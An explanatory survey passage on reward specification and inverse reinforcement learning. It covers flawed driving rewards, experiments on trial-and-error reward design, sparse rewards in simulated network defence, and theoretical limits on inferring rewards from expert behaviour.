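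Estimates by Knox and colleagues imply that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has a police-reported collision roughly every 2,000 km. So by the scores of even B, the more cautious expert, it would be worth sending out a car that crashes ten times as often as a drunk teenager. B would have to score a crash at about −2,000 to hold the car to the drunk teenager's standard, and at about −75,000 to hold it to a sober teenager's. B probably didn't mean to accept so much risk, but −200 looks severe next to +10 for a safe drive.

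### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues looked for this kind of error in 19 papers on self-driving agents, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten of the papers in detail, often with help from the original researchers, and developed eight "sanity checks". A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a definite fault, while failing one of the other four is only a warning.

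One check is for unsafe reward shaping, in which the designer mixes hints about how to drive with the goals. Thirteen of the 19 papers had such hints, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In a racing game, the researchers noticed that their car took poor lines through bends because its reward kept it in the middle of the track. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem, but none of the eight closely studied papers with hints kept them separate from the true reward or discussed whether they were safe.

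A goal such as saving fuel can also conflict with safety, since it discourages the hard acceleration that might avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues explain that this is harmless if the weights are right, because the agent then gives up some safety only where the fuel saved is worth more. But an agent that gives up safety to stay in the middle of the lane gains nothing that anyone wants.

Another check compares how a reward ranks two trajectories with how people would agree to rank them. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and the crash scored higher in seven of those nine. The table shows four of the nine and adds the return for a successful drive.

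| Published reward | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Isele and colleagues, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |

The CARLA reward gives one point for every metre of progress. As Knox and colleagues describe it, damage runs from 0 to 1 and is weighted by 0.00002, so wrecking the car cancels out 0.02 millimetres of progress. In Wang and colleagues' reward, a collision subtracts 50 points, but a parked car loses thousands because it is not moving at the desired speed. Both rewards include a collision penalty, and a reader could easily assume it was large enough.

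The check for risk tolerance covers rewards that rank a crash below parking and parking below a successful drive. It finds the indifference point, the probability p of success at which driving and parking are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For Isele and colleagues' reward, p is (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or 0.83. That is about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward implies accepting a collision every 0.11 km. The other reward that ranked the crash below parking implies one every 1.02 km. A car that only just met this standard, the strictest of the nine, would still crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

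The time limit also affects the acceptable crash risk. Isele and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second, so a car that stays parked until the 20-second limit loses 1 point. For intersections with a blocked view, they used a limit of 60 seconds, so a parked car would lose 3 points. If everything else stayed the same, the acceptable crash risk would rise from one in six to about one in three. The time limit probably served to keep training short, but the longer one would make the car take more risk where it can see less.

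These figures are rough. Knox and colleagues often had to assume a trip length of 1 km, they ignored discounting, and one of the seven rewards that favoured the crash came from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But the gaps are too large for these details to explain. A more serious objection is that a realistic crash penalty might teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

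The last of the four stricter checks is for loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress. When a trained agent does something undesirable, the designer edits the recorded run just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then calculates the return for both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already noticed them and adjusted the numbers.

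The remaining checks ask whether:

- the reward leaves out something people care about, such as passengers' comfort
- two terms count the same harm, as a collision penalty and a repair bill would
- the designer tuned the reward until the agent performed well
- the published description omits details such as the discount factor or the time limit.

All eight research teams that described their design process tuned their rewards by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers studied closely described its task completely.

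Experts can also choose the wrong thing to measure, even when the choice seems obvious, such as a taxi's progress towards its destination. A taxi that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found similar problems in a separate review of driving rewards, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the rewards just added their terms together, and many gave the same penalty for a minor bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The only method the reviewers found for validating a reward was the eight checks, and they consider it impractical to search for loopholes by hand in a task as complex as driving.

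### Scoring moments instead of totals

Published rewards reveal little about what their designers were thinking. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) therefore watched people design rewards. They first surveyed 24 practitioners at companies and universities, 22 of whom had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen had judged the reward by watching the trained agent, but only two had used it to score example trajectories, which would have let them compare its ranking of the trajectories with their own.

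Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the task metric written as a reward, next to the reward that one participant chose.

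| Agent's state | Task metric | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Under the participant's reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. The numbers still seem sensible, since the participant rated being hungry and thirsty as the worst state and being neither as the best.

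A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used. The agent earns 0.3 points per step walking to the food and 1 point per step eating for ten steps, then becomes thirsty and loses 1 point per step walking back. The trip takes 28 steps and earns 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 points. Staying at the water for 28 steps earns about 8.4. The trip is actually worse than this, because the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food.

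The participant had scored how good each state is, but the algorithm adds up the scores over the whole run. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants thought this way, and they consider it the main cause of faulty rewards. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant warned that an agent would collect points at the water if it earned a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet still gave that state a reward of 0.5.

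Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by calculating its best policy and checking whether that policy did as well on the task metric as it should. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of participants had written a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts.

Many participants also seem to have tuned their reward to one algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, one participant's discarded reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per run during training with one of these algorithms, compared with 0.2 steps for the submitted reward.

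This 68% is less convincing than the 53% because participants had tried about four rewards each, which gave each submission several chances to score below an earlier attempt. A discarded reward counted as clearly better if it gained four more fed steps per run. A larger experiment without participants gives better evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed with them, then changed the algorithm's learning rate and ranked them again. The rank correlation was 0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, but a different discount factor also changes which policy is best under some rewards.

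Most participants were students, they had only an hour, and they worked on a single toy problem. They could also earn a bonus if their agent did well, which gave them a reason to add hints. The exercise was otherwise unusually easy. Participants knew the task metric and could have copied it into the four boxes, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants still added hints. Experts in medicine or network defence often have no such metric to copy.

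### Simpler rewards in network defence

If experts' detailed numbers are unreliable, one remedy is to use fewer of them. Bates and colleagues compared detailed and sparse rewards in Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines, and in MiniCAGE, a faster and corrected version of CAGE 2. They trained 25 agents for each reward and setting, and tested each on 1,000 runs of 100 steps.

The "ground-truth score" used to compare the agents is the highest number of machines compromised at once during each step. A count at the end of the step would miss some compromises. If an attacker took a third machine and the defender restored it within the same step, the final count would be two, but the score would be three. Lower scores are better, and the table gives the averages.

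| Reward | Yawning Titan: compromised machines | MiniCAGE: compromised machines | MiniCAGE: hits on operational server per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 while the network is safe | 2.69 | 1.29 | 0.28 |
| −1 only on disaster | 10.29 | 2.77 | 4.93 |
| Both of these | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.56 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested | not tested |
| Detailed reward with action penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 | 0.03 |

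In Yawning Titan, "safe" means that no machine is compromised and "disaster" means that all of them are. In MiniCAGE, the network is "safe" only while the attacker is still in the users' part of it, and "disaster" means that the attacker has hit the operational server. The detailed reward in MiniCAGE is the standard CAGE 2 reward.

The agents that earned a point for a safe network did best in both simulators. Their advantage was small in MiniCAGE, where the 95% confidence intervals were 1.24 to 1.34 for the sparse reward and 1.31 to 1.51 for the standard one. It was much larger in Yawning Titan, and largest when the attacker and defender acted in random order.

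In MiniCAGE, agents penalized only for disaster, meaning a hit on the operational server, allowed 4.93 hits per run, more than any other agents. Bates and colleagues explain that as such an agent improves, disasters become rarer and it has less to learn from. In Yawning Titan, this kind of reward also expresses the aim poorly, because it penalizes losing 49 of 50 machines no more than losing none.

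They recommend sparse rewards that fit the goal and that the agent encounters often. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, written after a workshop with 25 specialists. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the workshop is not independent confirmation.

### Wrong numbers or poor learning

The Yawning Titan results are weaker evidence against experts' numbers than they first appear. Agents trained on a reward of −1 per compromised machine, which is almost the ground-truth score, did about as badly as agents trained on the detailed reward. The penalties for defensive actions, the most arbitrary part of the detailed reward, therefore made little difference on average.

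When the attacker always moved first, the agents that earned a point for a safe network learned to restore a machine at every step, so that each step ended with a clean network. The detailed reward subtracts 0.5 for each restore, so this policy would have scored −50 per run under it. The agents trained on the detailed reward averaged about −658, which means they had failed to learn a policy that scores much better on their own reward.

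An agent's poor performance is not enough to show that an expert chose the wrong numbers. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) divided every penalty in CAGE 2 by ten, which leaves the exchange rates between them unchanged. Against an attacker that explores the network methodically, the agents' average score on the original reward still fell from −17.0 to −43.7. In another version, they changed the exchange rates by raising the larger penalties tenfold and leaving the smallest at 0.1. The score was then −42.2. Neither change made a significant difference against an attacker that already knew the network's layout.

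In MiniCAGE, which agents are better depends on how much a firm values each machine. The simple-reward agents protected most of the important machines better but the operational server worse. In the worst 5% of their results, they also had more compromised machines, 3.11 on average compared with 2.02.

Scoring the agents on the standard CAGE 2 reward doesn't settle the matter either. The agents trained on that reward had a better mean than the simple-reward agents (−0.99 per step against −1.37) but a worse median (−1.09 against −0.97). Bates and colleagues attribute the simple-reward agents' lower mean to occasional hits on the operational server. The published averages do not support this, since 0.25 extra hits at 10 points each come to only 0.025 points per step. Bates and colleagues also suggest that the surest way to protect the server may be to sacrifice other machines and keep the attacker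 stuck near the server, which they consider untenable in practice. That view is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what matters, like those the CAGE 2 designers made.

The ground-truth score contains such a judgement too. It was designed not to favour any of the training rewards, but it counts a user's laptop and the operational server as equally important. It also applies no penalty for the defender's actions, so a policy that restores a machine at every step gets an excellent score in Yawning Titan, although the staff of a real firm would object to such constant resets. In MiniCAGE, by contrast, the omission favours the agents trained on the other rewards, which restored machines 86 times per run, compared with 66 for the simple-reward agents.

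### Faults of procedure

People who favour written rewards can accept most of this evidence and still blame the way experts chose the numbers. The driving researchers tuned their weights until the agent behaved acceptably. The participants in the grid-world exercise typed four numbers, and nobody asked them whether they would rather have an agent that drank all day or one that ate and was sometimes thirsty. Keeney's trade-off questions are about exactly this kind of choice, between whole outcomes instead of single moments.

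Some of the remedies take little effort. A designer can find most of the faults in the driving rewards by calculating the returns for a crash, a parked car and a successful trip. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn, a separation that Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg proposed.

Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. This is easier for outcomes that already have an official price. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would count as an $11.60 cost of a trip. The figure is still a judgement, but a public agency has had to defend it. Other terms, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, have no official price.

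Sparse rewards are the same kind of remedy, since an expert still has to write them. They work well in network defence partly because each run begins with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent can earn reward from the start by keeping it that way. Bates and colleagues do not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere. In driving, an obvious sparse reward is 1 for arriving safely and 0 otherwise. This sets the crash penalty to zero, which is worse than A's or B's number. A crash then earns the same reward as staying parked, so the best policy is to drive even when a crash is almost certain.

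This defence is still mostly untested. None of these studies compared rewards from careful questioning with rewards that experts set directly, and Keeney's studies of pilots and a nurse were small. The studies do show that an expert's first numbers, taken literally, are poor evidence of what the expert wants.

Booth and colleagues conclude that engineers should treat a written reward as an observation about the expert's aims, as inverse reward design does. That method assumes that designers choose rewards that work in the environments they have in mind. The results partly fit this assumption, because far more of the rewards worked in the easy layouts than in the hard ones. But the method also assumes that designers choose a reward for the behaviour it produces. Many participants instead scored each state by how good it seemed, so an analyst who relied on this second assumption would also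 misread their numbers.

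## Can the evidence single out one reward?

If an expert's written numbers are only evidence about what the expert wants, we need to ask how far they narrow down the candidate reward functions, just as we do for recorded choices and answered comparisons. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited evidence of the available kind would rule out every other candidate. Most kinds of evidence would still leave more than one. This is often harmless because all the remaining candidates would make an agent behave the same way, but fairly ordinary changes can make the ambiguity harmful.

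### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Optimal behaviour cannot rule out three kinds of reward discussed earlier: a reward of zero everywhere, a rescaled version of the true reward, and the true reward with potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add a fourth, which they call S′-redistribution. If an action can have several results, an analyst can raise the reward for one and lower it for another, as long as the average stays the same. Expert A scores a safe drive at 10 and a crash at −50, so a drive with a 10% crash risk is worth 4 on average. Scoring a safe drive at 0 and a crash at 40 also gives an average of 4. If parking is worth 0, a driver will set off equally often under either reward, so even a million recorded trips at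 this level of risk would not show whether the driver fears crashes or enjoys them.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if some combination of rescaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

### What each source leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out what an analyst could not determine about the reward even with unlimited evidence of each common kind and an expert who behaved exactly as the analyst assumed.

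| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices of an expert who errs in a known way | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potential at every start; steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of runs of any length | Impossible steps only |
| Noiseless comparisons of runs of any length | Scale and impossible steps; in some environments, everything except the order and signs of the rewards |
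| Choices between gambles over whole runs | As for noisy comparisons of whole runs, plus scale |

An expert who makes more mistakes on close decisions reveals more about the reward than one who always takes the best action, because the mistakes show which decisions were close, while perfect choices don't show how much better the best action was. Noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones for the same reason. But this advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on people answering each question many times. The evidence in the row that leaves almost no ambiguity about the reward also requires asking some odd questions, such as whether one step of an attack is better or worse than no recording at all.

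An analyst who only wants the best policy for the environment the evidence came from can use almost any of these sources. The main exception is noiseless comparisons, which may not reveal a disagreement about risk like the one between experts A and B.

### When the environment or the discount changes

Suppose engineers use the inferred reward in a car with a different crash rate. All the rewards below fit the trips recorded at 10%.

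| Safe drive / crash | Value of driving at 10% crashes | At 1% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / −50 | 4 | 9.4 | −20 |
| 4 / 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 / 40 | 4 | 0.4 | 20 |
| −5 / 85 | 4 | −4.1 | 40 |

An agent with the last reward would park the improved car and drive the dangerous one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action's transition probabilities change, then for any value one chooses, some reward fits all the original behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment. This is a problem for the argument that inferred rewards, unlike copied actions, carry over to new situations.

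Nobody would believe that a driver scores a crash at 85, and an analyst who insists that crashes are bad can discard three of the four rows. But other plausible pairs remain, such as 6 and −14 or 15 and −95, which both average 4 at a 10% risk. At a 20% risk, the first pair makes driving worth 2 and the second makes it worth −7. A and B disagree in this way, and the recordings do not resolve it. An analyst could instead attach rewards only to states and actions, which prevents shifting reward between outcomes, but the score for "drive" would then depend on the old crash rate. Recordings at two different crash rates would help more, since they give two equations for the two unknown scores.

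A new discount factor causes trouble through shaping. Suppose the inferred reward contains a shaping term that was harmless at the expert's discount factor γ₁, and engineers train an agent with γ₂. The discounted extras then add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) × [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

When the two discount factors are equal, only the constant −Φ(s₀) remains. Otherwise the agent in effect earns (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s) for every state s it enters. If the potential of being parked is 1,000 and the factors are 0.99 and 0.98, the agent gets 10 points for every step it stays parked, as much as A awards for a whole safe drive. The expert's behaviour is consistent with a potential of any size, so even a tiny difference between the discount factors can outweigh the real reward.

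### Goals and competence

All of this assumes that the analyst knows how the expert's aims lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which stands for everything that turns the person's wants into actions, including skill, habits and biases. The analyst observes only the resulting policy, p(R).

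Take a driver who always sets off at a 10% crash risk. At least three descriptions fit perfectly:

- a competent driver with reward R
- a perfectly perverse driver with reward −R, who always picks the worst available option
- an indifferent driver with a reward of zero, who sets off out of habit.

Every reward fits some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply produce the observed policy. Watching the driver in more environments does not help, since each planner can also account for whatever the driver does there. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Everitt and others on corrupted rewards, which says that whatever an agent does without knowing the true reward, some possible reward makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

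The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can have a much shorter description than the behaviour itself. The indifferent driver, whose planner just repeats the recorded behaviour and whose reward is zero, comes close to this minimum. So does a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the driver did and 0 for anything else.

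The description most people would accept is probably longer, because it must also specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. For example, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full description of the planner would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. The conjecture also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the intended answer is the shortest. The problem of the perverse driver needs less argument, because simplicity can hardly distinguish a goal from its reverse when replacing R and p with their opposites adds only two minus signs.

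The analyst has one equation, p(R) = observed policy, and two unknowns, the planner p and the reward R. In chess the rules supply R, so the analyst can solve for p. In a task so easy that everyone performs it perfectly, the analyst knows p and can solve for R. In network defence or intensive care, people are unsure of both. The analyst therefore cannot tell, for example, whether a network defender who often restores clean machines is cautious or mistaken.

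Armstrong and Mindermann do not think this makes the task hopeless. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions. Even a very weak one, that drivers do not try to crash, rules out the perverse driver.

Stronger assumptions about how people make decisions can narrow down the reward further. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes several attempts. Reddy and others recovered more accurate rewards by inferring people's mistaken beliefs about how an environment works. Chan and others found that an expert with a known type of irrationality can reveal more about the reward than a perfect expert does. Rohin Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar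 tasks, but concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

An analyst can also ask the defender, "Would you have restored that machine if you had known it was clean?" The answer suggests whether the restoration was a mistake ("no") or a preference ("yes"). This treats people's considered answers as more reliable than their actions, which is itself a normative assumption, but most people would accept it. The argument therefore rules out only inferring aims from behaviour without any assumptions, which no method in use attempts. The harder problem is judging degree, such as how much of a defender's caution is preference and how much is error.

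### When the model of the expert is slightly wrong

Even a sensible behavioural model is never exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model produces only a small error in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this using a distance between rewards that ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

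| What the analyst gets wrong | Possible error in the reward |
|---|---|
| How noisy the expert's choices are | None, however large the mistake |
| The expert's discount factor | About 0.5, however small the mistake |
| The transition probabilities | About 0.5, however small the mistake |
| The expert's choice probabilities | Close to 1, however small the mistake |

A wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the reward. At a distance of 0.5, two rewards have almost nothing in common. The results for the discount factor and the transition probabilities arise because shaping and redistribution cancel only at the values the analyst assumed. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

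A simple example illustrates the last row. In the usual noise model, a driver who values a trip 0.01 more than parking sets off 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less sets off 49.75% of the time. If an analyst's estimate is off by half a percentage point, the inferred preference can come out backwards, and an agent trained on it will make the wrong choice every time. The error would matter little to this driver, but it counts as a complete failure because the distance doesn't take into account how strong the preferences are. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that others may allow weaker guarantees.

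Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they begin with a negative result. For any set of recordings in a task with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical expert who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, yet for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. In their example, this expert is far more likely than the model predicts to choose actions in a narrow range around the recorded one, but only if the expert's true reward is extreme. Real people are unlikely to have biases that coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

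For less contrived experts, Hong and colleagues prove that

expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average divergence between the expert's real choice probabilities and the model's, over the situations the expert visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a weight starts to make an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive again. Many natural biases satisfy this condition, but a simple navigation problem in the same paper does not.

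The guarantee is reassuring in form and can be very loose in practice. If the expert's discount factor is γ* and the analyst assumes γ̃, the paper bounds the divergence by

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this comes to 500, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

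The experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated experts either underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, simulated experts either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the assumed model of the expert. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. These players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the network's imitation of the players.

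Each of these tests had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a single reward fits the data best, and they measured error by the distance between two rewards' parameters. Skalse and Abate object to both choices because most real data fit many rewards, and two rewards can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

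Much of the disagreement depends on how many rewards the analyst considers. If any function is allowed, the inferred reward can contain an enormous potential that dominates when the discount factor is slightly off. This cannot happen if the only unknown is the value of the goal. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among the candidates. Experts can therefore help even when they cannot supply weights. A short list of features from them makes the inference less sensitive to small errors about human behaviour, though the inference will fail badly if the list leaves out something the expert cared about.

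### Experts who want different things

Suppose 70% of drivers always take the £2 toll road and 30% never do. The totals are the same as in the earlier toll example, so maximum-entropy IRL returns the same weights. These weights describe every driver as mildly preferring the toll road and taking it on seven trips out of ten, but none of the drivers behaves this way. An agent trained on this reward always takes the toll road, which suits 70% of drivers but is wrong on every trip for the other 30%.

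An analyst who knows which trips belong to which driver can spot the problem quickly. Under the fitted reward, a driver would make the same choice ten times in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰, or about 3%, yet every real driver does so. If the data contain only one anonymous trip per driver, the analyst cannot tell whether drivers have different fixed preferences or all vary their choices in the same way.

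One remedy is to sort the recordings into groups and infer a reward for each. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, do this for unlabelled runs by alternating between two steps:

1. For each run, calculate the probability that each type of expert produced it, given the current rewards.
2. Update each type's reward by maximum-entropy IRL, counting each run in proportion to that probability.

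If two equally common types of driver take the toll road on 90% and 10% of their trips, a single toll trip has a 90% chance of coming from the first type. Three toll trips by the same driver raise this to 99.9%.

The method also searches for rules that all the experts share. For each state that nobody visited, it checks whether forbidding that state would make the recordings more probable. In a test on a 6 by 6 grid, ten runs came from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither expert had any reason to visit. Forbidding an unused option raises the probability of the options people did use, so the method tends to classify options as forbidden when the experts simply had no interest in them. In network defence, it might produce a rule that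 defenders must never isolate a server because no recorded attack was serious enough to call for it.

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, instead assume that experts share a goal and differ in style. The reward of an expert with strategy i is

Rᵢ = R_task + αᵢ × R_style,i

Training penalises large style rewards, so whatever the strategies have in common tends to end up in the task reward. In one simulation, 20 strategies balanced a pole on a cart in different ways, such as leaning it left or right. The inferred task reward correlated with the true one at 0.998, compared with 0.51 for adversarial IRL on the pooled recordings. For a hopping robot with two strategies, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89.

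Chen and colleagues also had ten people guide a robot arm by hand through three table tennis strokes. The robot learned all three strokes and hit 83% of the balls after half an hour of training on each. But the method needs a label for each recording's strategy, and it requires all experts to do nearly as well as possible on a shared task. Everyone agrees that a table tennis player should return the ball, while Experts A and B disagree about the crash score. If one applied the method to them, the "task" score for a crash would probably be between −50 and −200, and the algorithm would treat the rest of their disagreement as a difference in style.

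Differences between experts may also reflect ability. Ravari, Jiang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Inverse Learning of Defense Policies Conditioned on Human Factor Models*, simulated operators in CAGE 2 who differed in three ways. Fatigue made them miss their chance to act, low expertise made their actions fail, and risk tolerance changed how much they minded the cost of acting:

reward = security − β × cost of the action

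A higher β describes an operator who is more willing to leave a threat alone. When adversarial IRL was given each operator's three factors, it estimated the operators' true rewards more accurately than a single model of all the operators did. The paper's definitions and results seem to list the factors in different orders, so it is hard to tell which factor helped most. The operators were imperfect learning agents, not people.

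In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, fatigue and expertise belong to the planner, and risk tolerance belongs to the reward. Ravari and colleagues did not have to use behaviour to separate the planner from the reward, because they supplied the factors themselves. A firm might get similar information, such as which operators were tired, from surveys or shift records. This is the kind of outside knowledge needed to separate goals from competence.

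These methods separate the experts but provide no way to choose between them. Hong and colleagues point out that reward learning in general leaves open whose reward to learn and how to combine different people's values.

### Several experts with the same reward

Experts who behave differently can also be a help, provided they want the same thing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who showed that a maximum-entropy expert's policy π fits every reward of the form

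r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the noise level, T gives the transition probabilities and v can be any function of the state. One expert's behaviour therefore leaves one free number for each state. A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor or environment gives a second formula for r, which must agree with the first.

In a simple example, an agent chooses at each step which of two rooms, A or B, to be in next. One expert ignores the future and chooses each room half the time, so both choices must give the same immediate reward. Another expert has a discount factor of 0.5 and chooses room B 73% of the time from either room. With a noise level of 1, the discounted future must be worth 1 point more after choosing B, so a step that begins in B gives 2 points more reward than one that begins in A. This difference can't be inferred from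 the first expert's choices, because that expert compares only the immediate rewards of two options that begin in the same room.

For the general case, Rolland and colleagues give a test that an analyst can run before collecting any data. For each action a, write the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, and stack the results for all actions. With |S| states, the two experts determine the reward up to an added constant exactly when

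rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1

The unknowns are the 2|S| values of v, one for each state and expert. The required rank is one less than this because no behaviour can reveal the constant. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features makes identification easier. However, the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, so Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for estimated probabilities.

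A single expert can be enough if the analyst already knows what one policy earns at each step, as in the study of fiction readers. If parking always scores 0, applying the formula to the action "park" gives |S| equations for the |S| unknown values of v. These have exactly one solution when γ is below 1, and the formula then uses v to give the reward of every other action. The expert has to choose the action with the known reward at least occasionally in every state. A defender who never stands idle during an attack would not meet this condition if standing idle were that action.

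In some environments, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any task with a variable that changes on its own, such as the weather or the stock market. If a driver gets 5 points for every sunny day, the driver's choice of route won't reveal it. This ambiguity is harmless as long as no one can control the weather. The same paper gives conditions under which an analyst can train an optimal agent for a new environment without first identifying the reward.

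The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the experts share a reward. If one defender restores machines more often than another, an analyst who assumes a shared reward may conclude that the first is more patient and will use the difference to identify that reward, while an analyst who assumes equal patience will infer two different rewards from the same recordings. The analyst therefore needs independent evidence about why experts differ before applying the theorem, for example from comparing the same defender's choices on two networks.

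### Opponents

In games and in security, the right action also depends on what other people do. Economists call behaviour in such settings a Nash equilibrium when no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that infinitely many games can share one equilibrium, including games that differ in nontrivial ways.

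Suppose a defender can guard either a server or some laptops, and an attacker chooses one of them to attack. An attack on the unguarded server costs the defender 10, an attack on the unguarded laptops costs 2, and a guarded attack costs nothing. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. In equilibrium, the defender guards the server 5 times in 6 and the attacker goes for it 1 time in 6. The defender's two options then have the same expected loss:

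guard the laptops: 10 × 1/6 = 1.67

guard the server: 2 × 5/6 = 1.67

An analyst who treats the attacker as a fixed part of the environment sees a defender with two equally good options, so a reward of zero for everything fits perfectly. If a new attacker always targets the server, an agent trained on that reward has no reason to guard it. The five-to-one ratio between the losses appears in the attacker's choices, but an analyst can recover it only by assuming that the attacker has made the defender indifferent and that guarded attacks cause no loss.

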